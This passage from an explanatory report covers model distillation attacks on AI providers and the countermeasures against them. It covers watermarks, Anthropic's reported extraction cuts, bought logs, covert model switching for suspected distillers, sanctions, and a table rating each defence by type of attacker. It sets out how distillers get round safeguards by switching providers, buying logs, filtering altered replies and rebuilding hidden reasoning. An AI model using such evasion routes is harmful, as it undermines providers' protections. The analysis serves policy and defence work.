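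A provider that detects its watermark in a student model would still not know who collected the text, since the student's developer could have bought logs or downloaded a public dataset. Rewriting the replies may weaken the watermark, and a student that received only numerical grades would have no watermarked text to learn from. Watermarks are most useful against a company that sells its model openly and can be sued, and least useful against a criminal who keeps the student private.

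### Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99%

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it, and punishes persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

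These are Anthropic's measurements of its own service, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited them. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a day and Anthropic now detects 5 million, a fall of 95%. If they also take 20 million a day by a new method that Anthropic doesn't detect, the real fall is 75%.

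The figure also leaves out much of what a distiller can use, such as finished programs or Claude's grades of a student model's work, which may contain very little reasoning. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques. Even so, a fall of this size on the most valuable kind of data is the best result any provider has reported.

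### Other providers and bought logs

Later that month The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train models they released in October (relayed in NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI, whose API defences they considered looser. Nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm this.

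The timing is consistent with displacement, but the laboratories had other reasons to use Astra, which was new and very capable. OpenAI also says the campaign it links to Moonshot began on 1 July, two months before Anthropic began restricting new accounts. Zhipu's alleged switch from Claude Fable to less guarded models is a better-documented case.

If the report is right, Anthropic protected Claude, but both laboratories could still distil from another frontier model. A distiller needs only one good source, so the least protected of several similar models largely determines what it can get. Anthropic acknowledges this when it calls for model developers and cloud platforms to work together.

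Bought logs are harder to defend against, because the buyer has no account to check, limit or ban. Only defences applied to every customer's replies, such as watermarks and hidden reasoning, can affect the buyer. If a provider hides its model's reasoning from customers, their logs can't contain it in readable form. Providers could also forbid apps and routing services to sell their users' exchanges, but to enforce this they would have to find out which ones do.

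### Honest users

Anthropic says its filter's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Suppose a provider receives 100 million honest requests a day and 100,000 from distillers, and its filter blocks 0.1% of the honest requests and 95% of the distillers'. It would block about 100,000 honest requests and 95,000 from distillers, so more than half of the blocked requests would be honest. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so a few customers may pay for honest requests that were blocked.

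Some honest work also looks like distillation. Researchers who compare models score thousands of replies, and companies generate synthetic data to test their software. OpenAI looks for both activities as signs of distillation.

A customer whose request is refused knows about it and can complain, but the advisory also says that providers can move suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. For confirmed distillers, it also allows providers to secretly alter the answers. It recommends telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but providers can do this only if they know who those people are.

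A programmer wrongly suspected of distilling and secretly switched to a weaker model might spend days looking for a fault that the better model would have found, and an academic might publish results about the wrong model. Neither could appeal, because they wouldn't know about the switch. Deliberately wrong answers are worse still, and they seem to hurt honest users more than distillers. In *DistillGuard*, wrong answers in 30% of replies cut the teacher's maths score by 24% and the student's by only 2%. Distillers can also test replies and discard the bad ones, while customers usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. Openly refusing suspected distillers would tell them more about the filters but do less damage when the suspicion is wrong.

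### What governments have done

In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised American AI companies information about distillation campaigns and help in coordinating against them, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. WYSU (2026) describes the memorandum as a vow to crack down. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". The memorandum is a policy statement that creates no penalty for distillation. The September advisory has no legal force either, so providers can ignore its recommendations.

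H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would authorise sanctions on those responsible for distillation campaigns. The full House and the Senate must still pass it before it can become law. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions could come within weeks, according to The Next Web. The State Department's October sanctions over the Linwei Ding case concerned stolen files rather than distillation from a model's replies.

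Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the administration has also barred civilian government agencies from using DeepSeek's products. DeepSeek loses some potential customers as a result, but the ban doesn't stop it from collecting replies from other companies' models.

Sanctions could cost American companies with business in China money if China's commerce ministry carried out its threat of countermeasures. Lawmakers also have to avoid restricting authorised distillation, since CNAS notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers.

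### Can any of these measures succeed?

The case that defences can't stop distillation starts with those that change or withhold parts of a reply. *DistillGuard* argues that customers pay for the same ability that the student learns, which is turning a question into a good answer, so making replies less useful for training tends to make them less useful to customers. Jiang thinks watermarks and the detection of suspicious requests might escape this problem, because they needn't make replies worse. But watermarks don't prevent distillation, and distillers can evade detection by changing providers, buying logs or using an open-weight teacher that is nearly as good. Sanctions can't take back the replies that distillers have already collected.

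However, customers don't need everything that distillers need. A customer who wants a program repaired can do without the model's full reasoning, which is especially valuable to a distiller. Customers also need far fewer replies than a laboratory that wants to improve its model broadly. This difference in volume makes large distillation campaigns detectable, but it doesn't help with small projects.

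A defence can be useful without preventing distillation altogether, which the case against these measures also leaves out. A laboratory that needs three more months to collect its data will train on an older teacher, and its student will be further behind at release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that stopping distillation was ultimately a technical question, according to Semafor. The tests so far suggest that technical measures can delay distillers and make their work more expensive, though nobody has measured by how much for a real laboratory.

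Libon and colleagues warn that a defence whose protection is overstated may be worse than none, because companies and regulators may rely on it and stop looking for a better one. They recommend judging defences against a distiller that can spend up to the cost of its next-best alternative. For a laboratory whose alternative is months of its own reinforcement learning, that budget is far larger than the budgets in most published tests.

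The ratings in this table are judgements based on these tests and on the reported campaigns. "Altered replies" means changes that an honest customer could tolerate.

| Distiller | Identity checks and limits | Detection across accounts | Hidden reasoning | Altered replies | Watermarks | Law and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory barred from the service | Some effect: accounts cost more | Strong, until it changes provider | Some effect: it can rebuild traces | Weak: it filters replies | Weak: proof is hard to use abroad | Some effect if it has foreign business |
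| Rival with lawful access | Strong: the provider can refuse it | Rarely needed | Some effect | Weak | Useful in a lawsuit | Strong: it can be sued |
| Small firm or academic | Weak: it stays within normal limits | Weak | Strong for maths, weak for programming | Some effect where it can't check answers | Useful against a firm | Strong against a firm |
| Hobbyist | Weak: public datasets need no account | Weak | Strong: rebuilding traces takes skill and computing power | Some effect | Weak | Weak |
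| Malicious user | Some effect: anonymous accounts are harder to get | Weak: few requests | Some effect, but refusals matter more | Some effect | Weak: the student stays private | Some effect if identified |
| State | Weak: it works through companies or spies | Some effect | Some effect | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Insider at the provider | None | None | None if they can read the original traces | None if they can copy unaltered replies | Some effect | Strong, unless they leave the country |
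| Anyone who buys logs | None | None | Some effect: logs hold only what customers saw | Some effect, but only if every customer gets them | Some effect, but they don't identify the collector | Weak: the buyer may never have agreed to the terms |
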